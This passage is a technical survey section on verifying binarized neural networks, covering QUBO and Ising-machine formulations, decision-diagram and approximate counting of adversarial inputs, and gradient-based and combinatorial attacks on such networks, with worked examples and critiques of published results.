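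Two things could reduce the computation needed. Boyer and colleagues, who propose the same combination for ReLU networks, point out that more neurons become stable as the solver branches, so the SDPs get smaller deeper in the tree. A solver could also compute an SDP bound once at the start and use LPs for the rest of the search. For the image above, that first bound would have proved robustness without any branching.

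## Can Ising machines and quantum annealers verify these networks?

Ising machines and quantum annealers can show that a BNN is not robust by finding an input that it misclassifies. By themselves they can't prove that a network is robust, because they search for good solutions without establishing that no better one exists.

The Ising problem comes from a physical model of magnetism. It asks for values of the variables s₁, …, sₙ, each +1 or −1, that minimize

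E(s) = Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ bᵢsᵢ.

The first sum runs over pairs of variables, the numbers J and b define the problem, and there are no constraints. Physicists call E the energy and the variables spins. Substituting s = 2q − 1 gives the same problem with 0/1 variables, called quadratic unconstrained binary optimization (QUBO). Quantum annealers, other Ising machines and ordinary algorithms all accept this format, so researchers can compare them on the same problem, as *Neural and Tensor Networks in the Study of Quantum Annealing Processors* (2026) points out.

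### From a neuron to a penalty

Verification has constraints, so they have to become part of the energy. Each one turns into a penalty, an expression that is zero when the constraint holds and positive when it fails. For the first hidden neuron of the small network, the penalty is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2h₁ − v)²,

where v is an extra ±1 variable that the solver may choose freely. There are four cases:

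| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | h₁ and v that give zero | 2h₁ + v |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 and −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 and 1 | −1 |
| −3 | −1 and −1 | −3 |

The penalty can therefore reach zero exactly when h₁ is the majority value of the inputs. If h₁ is wrong, the expression in brackets is a nonzero even number, so the penalty is at least 4. Expanding the square leaves a constant and products of two variables, as the Ising format requires. The second neuron needs the same penalty with −x₃ in place of x₃ and its own extra variable. A limit of two flips becomes the equation x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 + t₁ + t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are two more ±1 variables.

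Singh and colleagues write the neuron's penalty with 0/1 variables as (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − 2q_h − a)². This is a quarter of the expression above, so a wrong output incurs a penalty of at least 1. The penalty is zero when 2q_h + a equals the number of true inputs. The bits q_h and a then write that number in binary, and the leading bit, q_h, is the neuron's output. The same method works for any neuron with 2ᴺ − 1 inputs, using N − 1 extra bits. They therefore pad a 28 × 28 image from 784 to 1,023 inputs, which requires nine extra bits per neuron. The odd number of inputs also ensures that no pre-activation is zero.

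Their published penalty for the logical operation NOT, 2qᵢqₖ − qᵢ − qₖ, is missing a constant of +1. Their general formula squares this expression, which then equals 1 when the constraint holds and 0 when it fails.

### How large must a penalty be?

Singh and colleagues minimize the number of flipped pixels while requiring the network to make an error. The energy is the number of flips plus a penalty weight λ times the sum of all penalties.

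In the small network with at most two flips, the only counterexample, (−1, −1, 1), satisfies every constraint and has energy 2. Flipping only x₁ and falsely setting h₁ to −1 also appears to cause a misclassification, and this state has energy 1 + λ. The two states tie when λ = 1, and the false one has lower energy when λ = ½. Any λ above 1 makes the counterexample the unique minimum.

Singh and colleagues set every weight to 1, arguing that the penalty for a violation is then about as large as the variation in the number of flips. They report that their lowest-energy solutions satisfied all constraints. But their largest problem allows 128 flips, and under this formulation a state with no flips and a few small violations could have less energy than a valid counterexample with ten flips.

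Any penalty weight λ greater than the flip limit k is safe, because a valid counterexample has an objective value of at most k and any violation adds at least λ. *Quantum Optimization in Loc(Q)ation Science* (2026) proves a similar rule for its own class of problems, with a weight above the sum of the absolute objective coefficients. When the objective counts flips, that sum is the number of pixels that may change.

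However, large weights make the search harder. They overwhelm the objective, making solutions of different quality hard to tell apart, according to *A Tutorial on Formulating and Using QUBO Models* (2018). On quantum hardware, they also shrink the gap between the lowest energy and the next one, according to *Alleviating the quantum Big-M problem* (2023). *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers* (2026) demonstrates the problem on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a conventional chip designed for QUBO.

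Verification could avoid this conflict by dropping the objective, since any counterexample within the limit is enough. The minimum energy is then zero exactly when such a counterexample exists, for any positive penalty weights.

### Tests on small digit classifiers

Singh and colleagues trained four ten-class networks on black-and-white MNIST images, each with one hidden layer of seven neurons. They ran three solvers on ordinary computers:

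- Gurobi, which they stopped when the objective no longer improved.
- Simulated annealing, which changes variables at random and accepts fewer and fewer increases in energy as a simulated temperature falls.
- The free energy machine, which stores a probability for each variable, adjusts all of them by gradient steps at a falling temperature, and finally rounds them to 0 or 1.

The last three columns of the table give the number of constraints that each solver's solution violated.

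| Image size | Test accuracy | Pixels that may flip | Flip limit | Variables | Constraints | Gurobi | Simulated annealing | Free energy machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 43% | 16 | 8 | 276 | 533 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 × 7 | 41% | 32 | 32 | 413 | 2,643 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 × 11 | 62% | 64 | 32 | 676 | 8,020 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 28 × 28 | 66% | 256 | 128 | 2,235 | 1,027,318 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

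The free energy machine satisfied all constraints every time. Singh and colleagues then ran the original networks on its solutions and confirmed that the predicted class changed within the flip limit. These solutions prove non-robustness, but under generous limits that allow at least half of the selected pixels to flip. The networks are also easy for exact methods. Their seven hidden neurons have at most 128 joint states, and a verifier could use a small integer program to check each state that causes an error.

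The hardware tests used a two-class network with 28 × 28 inputs and three hidden layers of at most three neurons each. The adversary could flip up to 15 pixels, and the resulting problem had 113 variables and 1,273 constraints. The Digital Annealer satisfied all constraints in 0.37 seconds, simulated annealing in 3.6 seconds and Gurobi in 61 seconds.

A D-Wave quantum annealer did much worse. It starts a physical system in a simple quantum state and gradually changes the system until its energy represents the problem. The best solution from 5,000 runs, which took 0.72 seconds in total, satisfied only 356 constraints.

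Exact enumeration would also settle this problem. Each flip raises or lowers each of the three first-layer sums by 2, so there are at most eight kinds of flip. There are only 490,314 ways to divide up to 15 flips among eight kinds, so a program could run the later layers for each.

### Attacks from imperfect solutions

A solution that violates some constraints may still contain a useful perturbation. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the flipped pixels from a solution, runs the network on the resulting image, and counts the attack as successful if the predicted class changes. A proof of non-robustness also requires checking that the number of flips is within the limit, because an imperfect solution may violate that constraint too.

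The design stores the QUBO coefficients in SRAM, the fast memory used on processor chips, and computes sums inside the memory to avoid moving data. It goes through the variables one at a time and flips each one if this lowers the energy. Lowering the memory's supply voltage causes random errors in the stored coefficients, which help the search escape poor solutions. Raising the voltage then makes these errors rarer, and the state settles.

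Vadlamani and colleagues simulated this design, using error rates measured on a prototype chip, for networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1. The table shows how many of 2,000 solutions produced a successful attack.

| Image size | Original class | Variables | In-memory design | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0 | 183 | 994 | 526 |
| 7 × 7 | 1 | 183 | 53 | 197 |
| 11 × 11 | 0 | 319 | 106 | 291 |
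| 11 × 11 | 1 | 319 | 373 | 460 |
| 28 × 28 | 0 | 1,066 | 438 | 1,110 |
| 28 × 28 | 1 | 1,066 | 1,510 | 484 |

The in-memory design found more attacks in two of the six cases. Low energy did not reliably indicate a successful attack. In every case, at least 1,998 of the design's 2,000 solutions had energies within 5% of the reference minimum, yet in one case only 53 of them changed the predicted class. The networks were weak, with accuracies of 16%, 70% and 56% in order of image size. The task had two classes, so reversing every answer of the first network would raise its accuracy to 84%.

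These results used more than 8 bits per coefficient, while the hardware estimates assume 8. For a neuron with 1,023 inputs, the penalty of Singh and colleagues has a coefficient of 2 for a pair of inputs and 262,144 for the output paired with the largest extra bit. No signed 8-bit scale can represent both accurately. With coefficients rounded to 8 bits, solutions to the largest problem still had similar energies on average, but the energies varied more and fewer solutions came close to the minimum. The reported gains of 178 times in speed and 1,538 times in power over an ordinary processor are projections from a chip built for another problem.

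### What would count as a proof of robustness

The best energy a solver finds is an upper bound on the minimum, so an Ising machine used in this way works as an attack in the sense of the first section. In the test on 11 × 11 images, simulated annealing's final solution violated one of 8,020 constraints. The same result could have come from a robust network, for which no solution satisfies all constraints. It was clear that simulated annealing had missed a counterexample only because the free energy machine found one.

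Singh and colleagues conclude that their results can correctly show whether a BNN is robust. However, every problem in their tables has a counterexample, so the experiments don't test whether the method can identify a robust network.

Proving robustness requires a lower bound on the energy. *Verifying the output of quantum optimizers with ground-state energy lower bounds* (2018) combines branch and bound with SDP lower bounds to check a D-Wave machine's answers on standard Ising problems. On some problems, the machine had returned a state with almost minimal energy but a markedly different pattern of spins from the true minimum. In verification, one of these states could encode a counterexample and the other a correctly classified input. A certified minimum would show whether the network is robust, but a classical exact solver has to do the hard part, which is producing the certificate.

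### The conditions of an exactness claim

In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a more general framework meant to give exact answers for activation functions made of finitely many straight or constant pieces, including the sign activation. They number the pieces in binary, so a neuron with κ pieces needs log₂ κ binary variables, rounded up. A sign activation has two pieces, so it needs one variable.

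They prove that this mixed-integer formulation is exact if a solver finds its global minimum. For the QUBO version, they add three conditions:

- The binary variables can represent an optimal solution exactly, including the amount by which each inequality holds.
- The penalty weights are large enough to rule out every invalid assignment.
- The solver finds the global minimum of the QUBO.

Without these conditions, they write, agreement with an exact solver is an empirical result and not a guarantee.

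For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, Li and colleagues bound the curve above and below with step functions. Their verifier is "asymptotically complete", meaning that it always gives an answer if the steps are small enough, unless the minimum margin is exactly zero. This guarantee again assumes that a solver finds the true minima.

The exactness theorem also excludes inputs that put a neuron exactly on a jump. Li and colleagues argue that such inputs have zero volume in non-degenerate networks. But an adversary can still choose one, and one such input, (0, 0, 0), changed the polynomial verdict on the small network.

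None of their experiments used a network with sign activations. On a small classifier for iris flowers, they compared a coherent Ising machine, which represents spins by pulses of light, with the exact solver Gurobi. With ReLU activations, the machine found the same number of vulnerable samples as Gurobi at all six perturbation limits. With sigmoid activations, it found 52 of 53 vulnerable samples at one limit and matched Gurobi at the other nine. A user who treated the machine's failure to find a counterexample as proof of robustness would have wrongly certified the missed sample.

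Exact integer programming was also faster than the Ising machine. On the ReLU network, Gurobi took 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds and the Ising machine took 2.5 to 12. On the QUBO version of the problem, Gurobi hit the five-second time limit at every perturbation size except the smallest. Translating a problem into a QUBO can therefore make Gurobi thousands of times slower. Singh and colleagues measured the Digital Annealer's lead over Gurobi on a QUBO, so their test doesn't show that the annealer is faster than an exact verifier.

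Li and colleagues also propose a hybrid method that could give proofs. An Ising machine generates a candidate pattern of neuron states, and a linear program checks whether any permitted input produces it and, if so, computes the smallest margin. If no permitted input produces the pattern, the method finds a small group of neurons whose states conflict and forbids that combination, much like the split search of Narodytska and colleagues. For a network with four inputs, at most five neurons in one layer are needed to explain a conflict, given the states of earlier layers. With 784 inputs, the limit is 785, which is too large to be of much help.

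On a network with four inputs and 24 hidden neurons, the method ran about 13 times faster with these short explanations than with standard cuts. But that test used Gurobi, not an Ising machine, to generate the candidate patterns. The method proves robustness only once it has shown that no allowed pattern remains, and a heuristic machine's failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Variables and connections

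Singh and colleagues use a separate variable for each product of a weight and an input that can change. In a black-and-white version of the MNIST networks from the SDP tests, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and only ±1 weights, the hidden layers alone have 784 × 500 + 500 × 500 = 642,000 such products if every pixel can flip. But the weights are fixed, so each product is either an input or its negation and doesn't need its own variable. Without the product variables, a neuron with n inputs would add only its output and about log₂ n extra bits, and the whole network would need a little over 10,000 variables.

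The number of connections is another obstacle. Squaring a sum creates a product for every pair of variables in it, so each neuron's penalty connects all its inputs to one another and to its output and extra bits. The in-memory design stores a coefficient for every pair, which takes 9.1 million bits for its largest test problem. It would need more than 800 million bits for the MNIST network, even with the smaller encoding and 8 bits per coefficient.

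On a D-Wave processor, each qubit connects directly to only a few others, so a variable with many connections needs a chain of several qubits that should act as one. This embedding increases the number of variables and couplings, so Singh and colleagues used only the smaller two-class network for their hardware tests. They attribute the Digital Annealer's better result to its full connectivity.

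## How many perturbations cause an error?

When the adversary can flip at most two inputs of the small network, the perturbation set has seven members, and the network misclassifies one of them, (−1, −1, 1). An exact verifier reports that the network is not robust, as it would if the network misclassified six of the seven. Quantitative verification distinguishes these cases by counting the errors.

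Yang and colleagues tested their SAT solver on robustness queries that mostly have a counterexample, so yes-or-no answers do little to distinguish the networks. The benchmark comes from Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*. They argue that training is statistical, so some errors are to be expected, and that designers usually claim only that a system works with high probability.

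Counting the perturbations that cause an error is harder than finding one. The network built from a SAT formula in the second section errs on exactly one input for each solution of the formula, so counting the network's errors also counts the formula's solutions. This makes the counting problem #P-hard, where #P is the class of problems that count the certificates for an instance of an NP problem.

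### Exact counts from decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a flow chart that asks about one variable at a time, always in the same order, and ends at 1 (true) or 0 (false). Paths that lead to the same remaining questions share their nodes. The first hidden neuron of the small network, which is true when at least two inputs are true, needs four nodes:

| Node | Variable | If true, go to | If false, go to |
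|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | B | C |
| B | x₂ | 1 | D |
| C | x₂ | D | 0 |
| D | x₃ | 1 | 0 |

Both B and C can lead to D, because exactly one input so far is true in either case and the earlier steps no longer matter. The second neuron counts "not x₃", so the two exits of D are swapped.

A neuron that outputs +1 when at least k of its n literals are true takes at most k(n − k + 1) nodes, or 10,100 for n = 200 and k = 100. Arbitrary real weights can require far more, because the running sum may take exponentially many values. For integer weights, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) give a bound in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* that grows with the number of inputs times the total size of the weights and threshold. They illustrate the idea with a neuron that has 0/1 inputs, weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, and a threshold of 0.52. This neuron computes the same function as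 h₂.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, combine such diagrams into one for the whole network:

1. They build a diagram of the perturbation set. A flip limit is a cardinality constraint, so the same construction works.
2. They link each first-layer neuron's diagram to a new variable for its output and join the results. The joint diagram relates every permitted input to the layer's outputs.
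3. They work out which output patterns can occur and build the next layer's diagram for those patterns only. With one flip, the small network can produce only (1, 1) and (1, −1).
4. They merge the two layers and eliminate the variables between them, then repeat this for later layers.
5. For each class, they add the condition that its score wins. This leaves one diagram per class, over the inputs alone.

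For the small network with no flip limit, the error diagram has only two nodes. It ends at 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both false, without testing x₃. A program counts errors by working back from the ends, adding the counts of the two branches at each node and doubling a branch's count for each variable it skips. Since x₃ can be true or false, two of the eight inputs cause errors. The two-flip limit requires at least one variable to stay true, which leaves one error. Counting takes a single pass through the diagram, so nearly all the time goes into building it.

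In 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi learned such diagrams by starting with a candidate, using a SAT solver to look for an input on which the diagram and the network gave different outputs, and correcting the diagram. According to Zhang and colleagues, this took 403 seconds for a network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and a limit of six flips. BDD4BNN took about 3 seconds for a network with ten hidden neurons, and scaled to networks with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons in four layers.

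Layer width limits the method more than the number of inputs does. The table gives average times over ten images for two of the networks, with a limit of eight hours and 128 GB of memory.

| Flip limit | Permitted inputs (of 100) | Time, one layer of 100 neurons (s) | Permitted inputs (of 784) | Time, layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 0.65 | 307,721 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 23 | 80 million | 5.7 |
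| 4 | 4.1 million | 653 | 16 billion | 6.6 |
| 5 | 79 million | 17,399 (one timeout) | 2.4 × 10¹² | 12 |
| 6 | 1.3 billion | out of memory | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 238 |

For the first network, running it on every permitted input would probably have been faster than using the diagrams at four and five flips. For the second, the diagrams counted sets too large to enumerate in a reasonable time. Without a flip limit, even small networks were difficult. One with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons took three hours and 153 million nodes.

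The diagrams also show which wrong digit an input is classified as. With two flips, the second network in the table made errors near only two of the ten images. The misclassified inputs near the 1 were all labeled 2, and those near the 5 were all labeled 3.

### Approximate counts from random constraints

An approximate counter needs only a solver that can find solutions and prove that none remain. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, describe the leading algorithm, ApproxMC, which takes a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ. It works as follows:

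1. List solutions until their number reaches a threshold that depends on ε. For ε = 0.8 the threshold is about 72. If the solutions run out first, return their exact number.
2. Otherwise, add random XOR constraints. Each one picks a random subset of the input variables and requires the number of true ones to be odd, or to be even, with equal probability. Any given solution survives with probability ½.
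3. Find a number m of constraints for which fewer solutions than the threshold remain. The m constraints divide all solutions into 2ᵐ cells of roughly equal size and select one of them.
4. List the solutions in that cell and multiply their number by 2ᵐ.
5. Repeat with new random constraints and return the median.

Suppose 100,000 perturbations cause an error. Ten constraints would leave about 98 of them and eleven would leave about 49, so the algorithm would probably stop at eleven. If it found 52 in the cell, it would estimate 52 × 2,048 = 106,496.

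The two errors of the small network without a flip limit show why one round isn't enough. The constraint "exactly one of x₁ and x₃ is true" keeps one of the errors and gives the correct estimate, 1 × 2 = 2. But "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true" keeps neither and gives 0, while the opposite constraint keeps both and gives 4. Larger cells make such deviations rarer, and the median discards most of those that remain. (In practice, ApproxMC would count two errors exactly in the first step.)

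If N is the true count and c the estimate, the guarantee is that

N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ.

The usual settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. An estimate of 1,000 then means that the true count lies between 556 and 1,800, though this may be wrong in up to one run in five. Narrower intervals take longer to compute. On three queries, Baluta and colleagues found that ε = 0.1 took 16 times as long on average as ε = 0.8, but changed the estimates by at most about 10%.

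Random sampling is a simpler alternative when errors are common. If 20% of the permitted inputs cause errors, testing 10,000 random inputs estimates that share to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence. But if one input in a billion causes an error, sampling needs billions of tests to find even a few. ApproxMC's guarantee is relative to the true count, however small, and a result of zero proves robustness.

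Clause encodings contain auxiliary variables, and if one of these can take either value, a single input appears as two solutions. Baluta and colleagues therefore count distinct inputs instead of solutions. They prove that every input that causes an error appears in at least one solution of their encoding, and that no other input does.

### Robustness, Trojan attacks and fairness

Baluta and colleagues built this method into a tool called NPAQ and ran it on 1,056 queries about 84 networks with one to three hidden layers. It answered 97.1% of the queries, each within 24 hours.

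The robustness queries used 10 × 10 black-and-white digits. With up to two pixels flipped, an estimated average of 561 of the 5,051 permitted images caused errors in a network with one layer of 100 neurons, compared with 789 in a network with layers of 50 and 20. Baluta and colleagues conclude that the first network has fewer adversarial inputs. The guarantee alone doesn't support this, because its tolerance allows true averages of 312 to 1,010 for the first and 438 to 1,420 for the second.

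Running the network on every perturbed image would have answered the robustness queries. Even the largest queries, with exactly five flips, cover only 75 million images, and a program using XNOR and popcount could run any of these networks on all of them in minutes. By contrast, NPAQ reached its 24-hour limit on 17 of the 30 five-flip queries for the largest network.

Zhang and colleagues checked 115 of NPAQ's estimates against exact counts and found 89 within the guaranteed range. With δ = 0.2, up to 23 misses would be expected, so the 26 observed could be due to chance. But some differences were large. For the first network in the table above, with two flips, the estimates averaged 875 and the exact counts averaged 1,806.

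The Trojan and fairness queries cover sets far too large to enumerate. In a Trojan attack, someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to estimate what share of the 2⁹⁶ images with the trigger received the chosen answer, then compared it with the success rate on test images. One network gave the chosen answer for 77.7% of the test images with the trigger but only 0.19% of all images with it. Nearly all of the 2⁹⁶ images look like random noise, so the rate on test images is a better measure of the danger from someone who adds the trigger to real digits.

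To measure fairness, Baluta and colleagues trained networks to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each query contains two copies of a network whose inputs differ only in one sensitive feature. In one network, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.1% of all possible inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. In another, it raised the prediction for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%. These percentages weight all combinations of features equally, including those that few or no real people have.

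### What a certified count guarantees

A counting program can contain mistakes that its theoretical guarantee doesn't cover. While building a certification system for ApproxMC, Tan and colleagues found that ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased and that some random seeds could cause an infinite loop. They also found a bug in how the underlying solver handled XOR constraints, and minor flaws in the published analysis of the algorithm.

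They proved the guarantee once for all runs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For each run, the counter writes a certificate that lists the number of XOR constraints in each round and the solutions it found. A verified checker receives the same random bits, reconstructs the constraints and tests every listed solution. It also needs a checked proof that the cell contains no other solutions, since a missing solution would make the estimate too low. The number of these proofs depends on δ but not on the number of variables, so the checker can skip most of the counter's solver calls.

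Yang and colleagues extended this system to BNNs by using the native neuron constraints and proof checker described earlier. They ran it on all 960 robustness queries with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and a time limit of 5,000 seconds. It produced counts for 832 queries and fully certified 827. The clause-based system produced counts for 663 but certified only 41, because its certificates had to record values for a very large number of auxiliary variables. On the queries that both certified, the native system was 218 times faster.

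Native constraints also helped without certificates:

| Counter | Answer | Form of the constraints | Queries counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBCount | exact | pseudo-Boolean | 0 |
| Ganak | exact | clauses | 424 |
| ApproxMC | approximate | clauses | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate | pseudo-Boolean | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | approximate | native counts | 868 |

These are the robustness queries of Baluta and colleagues, so enumeration could answer them too. Results on these queries compare the counters with one another but don't show that approximate counting is the best method for sets of this size.

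A certificate shows that the counter followed the algorithm correctly with the given random bits. It can't show that the bits were truly random, which the user has to trust, or that the count lies within the interval. Among 827 certified counts, the guarantee allows about 165 to fall outside their intervals on average. Counts below the threshold, however, are exact and don't depend on the random bits. A user who reruns the counter with new bits until the answer looks good loses the guarantee, even if every run has a valid certificate.

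### Does a uniform count measure risk?

An attacker who can search effectively needs only one error, however rare. On the small network with two flips, an attacker who picks permitted inputs at random needs seven attempts on average, but one who knows the weights can choose (−1, −1, 1) on the first attempt. The share of errors therefore measures resistance to random guessing better than resistance to a skilled attack.

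For accidental damage, the right measure is the probability of an error, but the permitted inputs are rarely equally likely. Suppose noise flips each input of the small network independently with probability p. The network makes an error exactly when x₁ and x₂ both flip, so the probability of an error is p², or 0.01% for p = 1%. If all inputs within two flips were equally likely, it would be 1/7, about 14%.

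Uniform counts also depend mostly on the largest permitted perturbations. With 100 pixels and up to four flips, 96% of the permitted images have exactly four flips. A network that errs after a single flip can therefore have a lower share of errors than one that is safe up to three flips but often fails at four. Shi and colleagues measure robustness by the distance to the nearest error, which would rank the second network as more robust. They also average this distance over all possible inputs. The average is 1.25 flips for the small network, but for an image classifier most possible inputs are noise.

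Weighted counting replaces the number of errors with their total probability. Baluta and colleagues assume a uniform distribution and leave weights to future work. A decision diagram needs only a small change to handle weights, which is to multiply each branch by its probability before adding. For the small network, this gives p² directly. It is harder to choose a distribution that describes the inputs the network will receive.

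## What have these networks shown about attacks, defences and verifiers?

An exact verifier can also show how often other methods go wrong. When an attack on an ordinary network fails, researchers often can't tell whether the network is robust or the attack is too weak. Nor can they tell, when an incomplete verifier finds no proof, whether the network is vulnerable or the bound is too loose. An exact verifier settles both questions for the BNNs it can handle. In one set of experiments, a standard gradient attack missed between 30% and 66% of the vulnerable images. A researcher who ranked defences by their resistance to that attack would sometimes have chosen the wrong one.

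### Checking attacks and verifiers against exact answers

The comparison uses four percentages of the test images:

- N is the percentage that the network classifies correctly.
- A is the percentage that it still classifies correctly after an attack.
- E is the percentage that an exact verifier proves robust.
- C is the percentage that an incomplete verifier proves robust.

Of N images, let A be the number for which the attack finds no adversarial example, E the number that are robust according to exact verification, and C the number that the incomplete verifier proves robust. An attack can miss adversarial examples but never finds one for a robust image, and a sound incomplete verifier can fail to prove a robust image robust but never certifies a vulnerable one, so N ≥ A ≥ E ≥ C. The attack misses (A − E)/(N − E) of the vulnerable images, and the incomplete verifier fails on (E − C)/E of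 the robust ones.

Jia and Rinard tested a small convolutional BNN on the 10,000 MNIST test images, allowing perturbations of up to 0.3 in max norm. The network classified 9,431 images correctly. The verifier EEV proved 6,642 of these robust and the other 2,789 vulnerable. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and moves the input back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it, found errors for 1,361 of the vulnerable images and missed the other 1,428, or 51%.

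The SDP tests described earlier allow a similar check on incomplete verifiers. At the smallest max-norm limit on the network with fewer zero weights, the mixed-integer solver proved 95 images robust. The SDP failed to prove robustness for at least 36 of them, and the LP for at least 81.

Such checks are possible only when the exact solver finishes, which it often doesn't for large networks or large perturbations. A miss rate measured on easier problems may not apply to these cases.

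### Why gradients through a sign activation mislead

Gradient attacks on BNNs use the straight-through estimator from training, which passes no gradient through neurons whose pre-activation is outside the interval from −1 to +1. The attack therefore follows the gradient of a substitute network. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, varied one input of a BNN with three hidden layers of 30 neurons and plotted its two class scores. The substitute network's scores behaved very differently, so its gradient was little help in choosing a direction.

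The small network defined in the first section shows how this can make an attack fail. Suppose its inputs are real numbers and the adversary may change each by up to 1.1. The network is robust only up to a limit of 1, so errors exist. At the clean input (1, 1, 1), the pre-activations are 3 and 1. The estimator ignores the first neuron, since 3 is outside its interval, and gives (1, 1, −1) as the gradient of the margin. The fast gradient method therefore lowers x₁ and x₂ by 1.1 and raises x₃ by 1.1, giving (−0.1, −0.1, 2.1). The second neuron now outputs −1, but the larger x₃ keeps the first at +1, so the margin is 1 and the attack fails. If the adversary may change each input by up to ε, the same step changes the first pre-activation to 3 − ε, so the method finds no error until ε exceeds 3, three times the true limit.

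Smaller steps don't help. After seven steps of 0.1 in the same direction, PGD reaches (0.3, 0.3, 1.7), where the pre-activations are 2.3 and −1.1. Both are outside the interval, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack stops.

Jia and Rinard replaced the estimator's derivative with that of the hyperbolic tangent, 1 − tanh²(r), which shrinks as r moves away from zero but never becomes zero. On the small network, PGD then continues past (0.3, 0.3, 1.7). Once the first pre-activation is closer to zero than the second, the first neuron has more influence on the gradient, and the attack begins to lower x₃. It then reaches (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1), where both neurons output −1 and the margin is −1. On one of their convolutional networks, the change raised PGD's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%.

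### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the network's errors in place. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, found that binarization can have this effect. They attacked MNIST networks with the fast gradient method at three max-norm limits. The table gives the remaining accuracy of their largest networks, which had 256 filters in the first layer.

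| Network | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74% | 34% | 17% |
| Binary | 89% | 83% | 78% |
| Binary with a learned scale | 73% | 37% | 16% |
| Full precision, trained against PGD | 95.9% | 92.9% | 85% |
| Binary with a learned scale, trained against PGD | 96.8% | 93.4% | 85.6% |

Multiplying the binary network's hidden activations by a small learned number removes its advantage over the full-precision network, even though its weights stay binary. Without this scaling, the binary network seems far more robust. Galloway and colleagues compare this plain version to defensive distillation, an earlier defence that masked gradients and gave a false sense of security.

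The size of the scores probably explains the effect. A BNN adds up many ±1 terms, so its scores can be far apart. Suppose the correct class scores 110 higher than every other class. The network converts scores into probabilities with exponentials, so every other class has a probability of at most e⁻¹¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the training error is then also zero, so the attack doesn't change the image. Dividing all the scores by 100 preserves their order but reduces the difference to 1.1, which gives the attack a nonzero gradient.

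After training against PGD, the scaled binary network slightly outperformed the full-precision one. With only 64 filters, it did worse, keeping 67% accuracy at a limit of 0.3 compared with 80.2%. These figures come from a single-step attack, so the exact accuracies could be much lower.

Galloway and colleagues also tried choosing a layer's binary weights at random each time the network ran, which made multi-step attacks much less successful. The random weights change the gradient from one step to the next, which can make an attack fail even if inputs that fool the network still exist. An exact verifier could check the network for one fixed choice of weights, but the proof wouldn't cover other choices.

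### An attack that works backwards through the layers

To avoid misleading gradients, Khalil and colleagues designed an attack that always uses the real BNN. Their method, IProp, starts from the outputs it would like the last hidden layer to have and works back to the image:

1. Find the ideal output of each neuron in the last hidden layer. This is +1 if the neuron has a larger weight in the rival's score than in the correct class's, and −1 if it has a smaller one. If the weights are equal, the neuron doesn't matter.
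2. Keep the neurons that already have their ideal output as targets, and add a small random sample of the others.
3. Solve an integer program to find outputs of the layer below that meet as many targets as possible. These outputs become the targets for the next layer down, and so on to the first hidden layer.
4. Find a permitted change to the image that meets as many first-layer targets as possible.
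5. Run the network on the changed image, and keep the change if it reduces the score margin. Then return to step 2.

The sample in step 2 is small because a small perturbation can't flip many neurons at once. In the small network, both hidden neurons have an ideal output of −1, and step 4 only has to find an input that makes both pre-activations negative, such as (−0.1, −0.1, 0).

Each integer program is NP-hard, but it covers only one layer. For networks with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, a solver found the best solution to each program in a few seconds. The method can still miss errors, because it sets targets for a layer before determining whether any permitted image can produce them.

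In 2018, Khalil and colleagues compared IProp with a multi-step version of the fast gradient method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They report that IProp performed better overall across a range of networks and perturbation limits. They also solved the full integer program for small networks, which gave the strongest possible perturbations. The gradient attack found weaker ones, which might not have been clear from comparing two attacks alone.

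### Training networks that a solver can check

Jia and Rinard used exact verification to evaluate defences on whole test sets. Their smaller network had two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The larger had four convolutional layers and two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, or about 62,000 hidden neurons in total for a CIFAR-10 image.

Jia and Rinard first made the networks sparse, since a weight of zero removes an input from a neuron's count. The usual method sets every weight below a threshold to zero, but it removes few weights from convolutional layers. Those layers reuse each weight at many positions in the image, so the remaining weights add a lot of work for the solver. BinMask, their method, gives each weight a second trainable number that determines whether the weight is used, and training gradually pushes these numbers towards values that remove weights.

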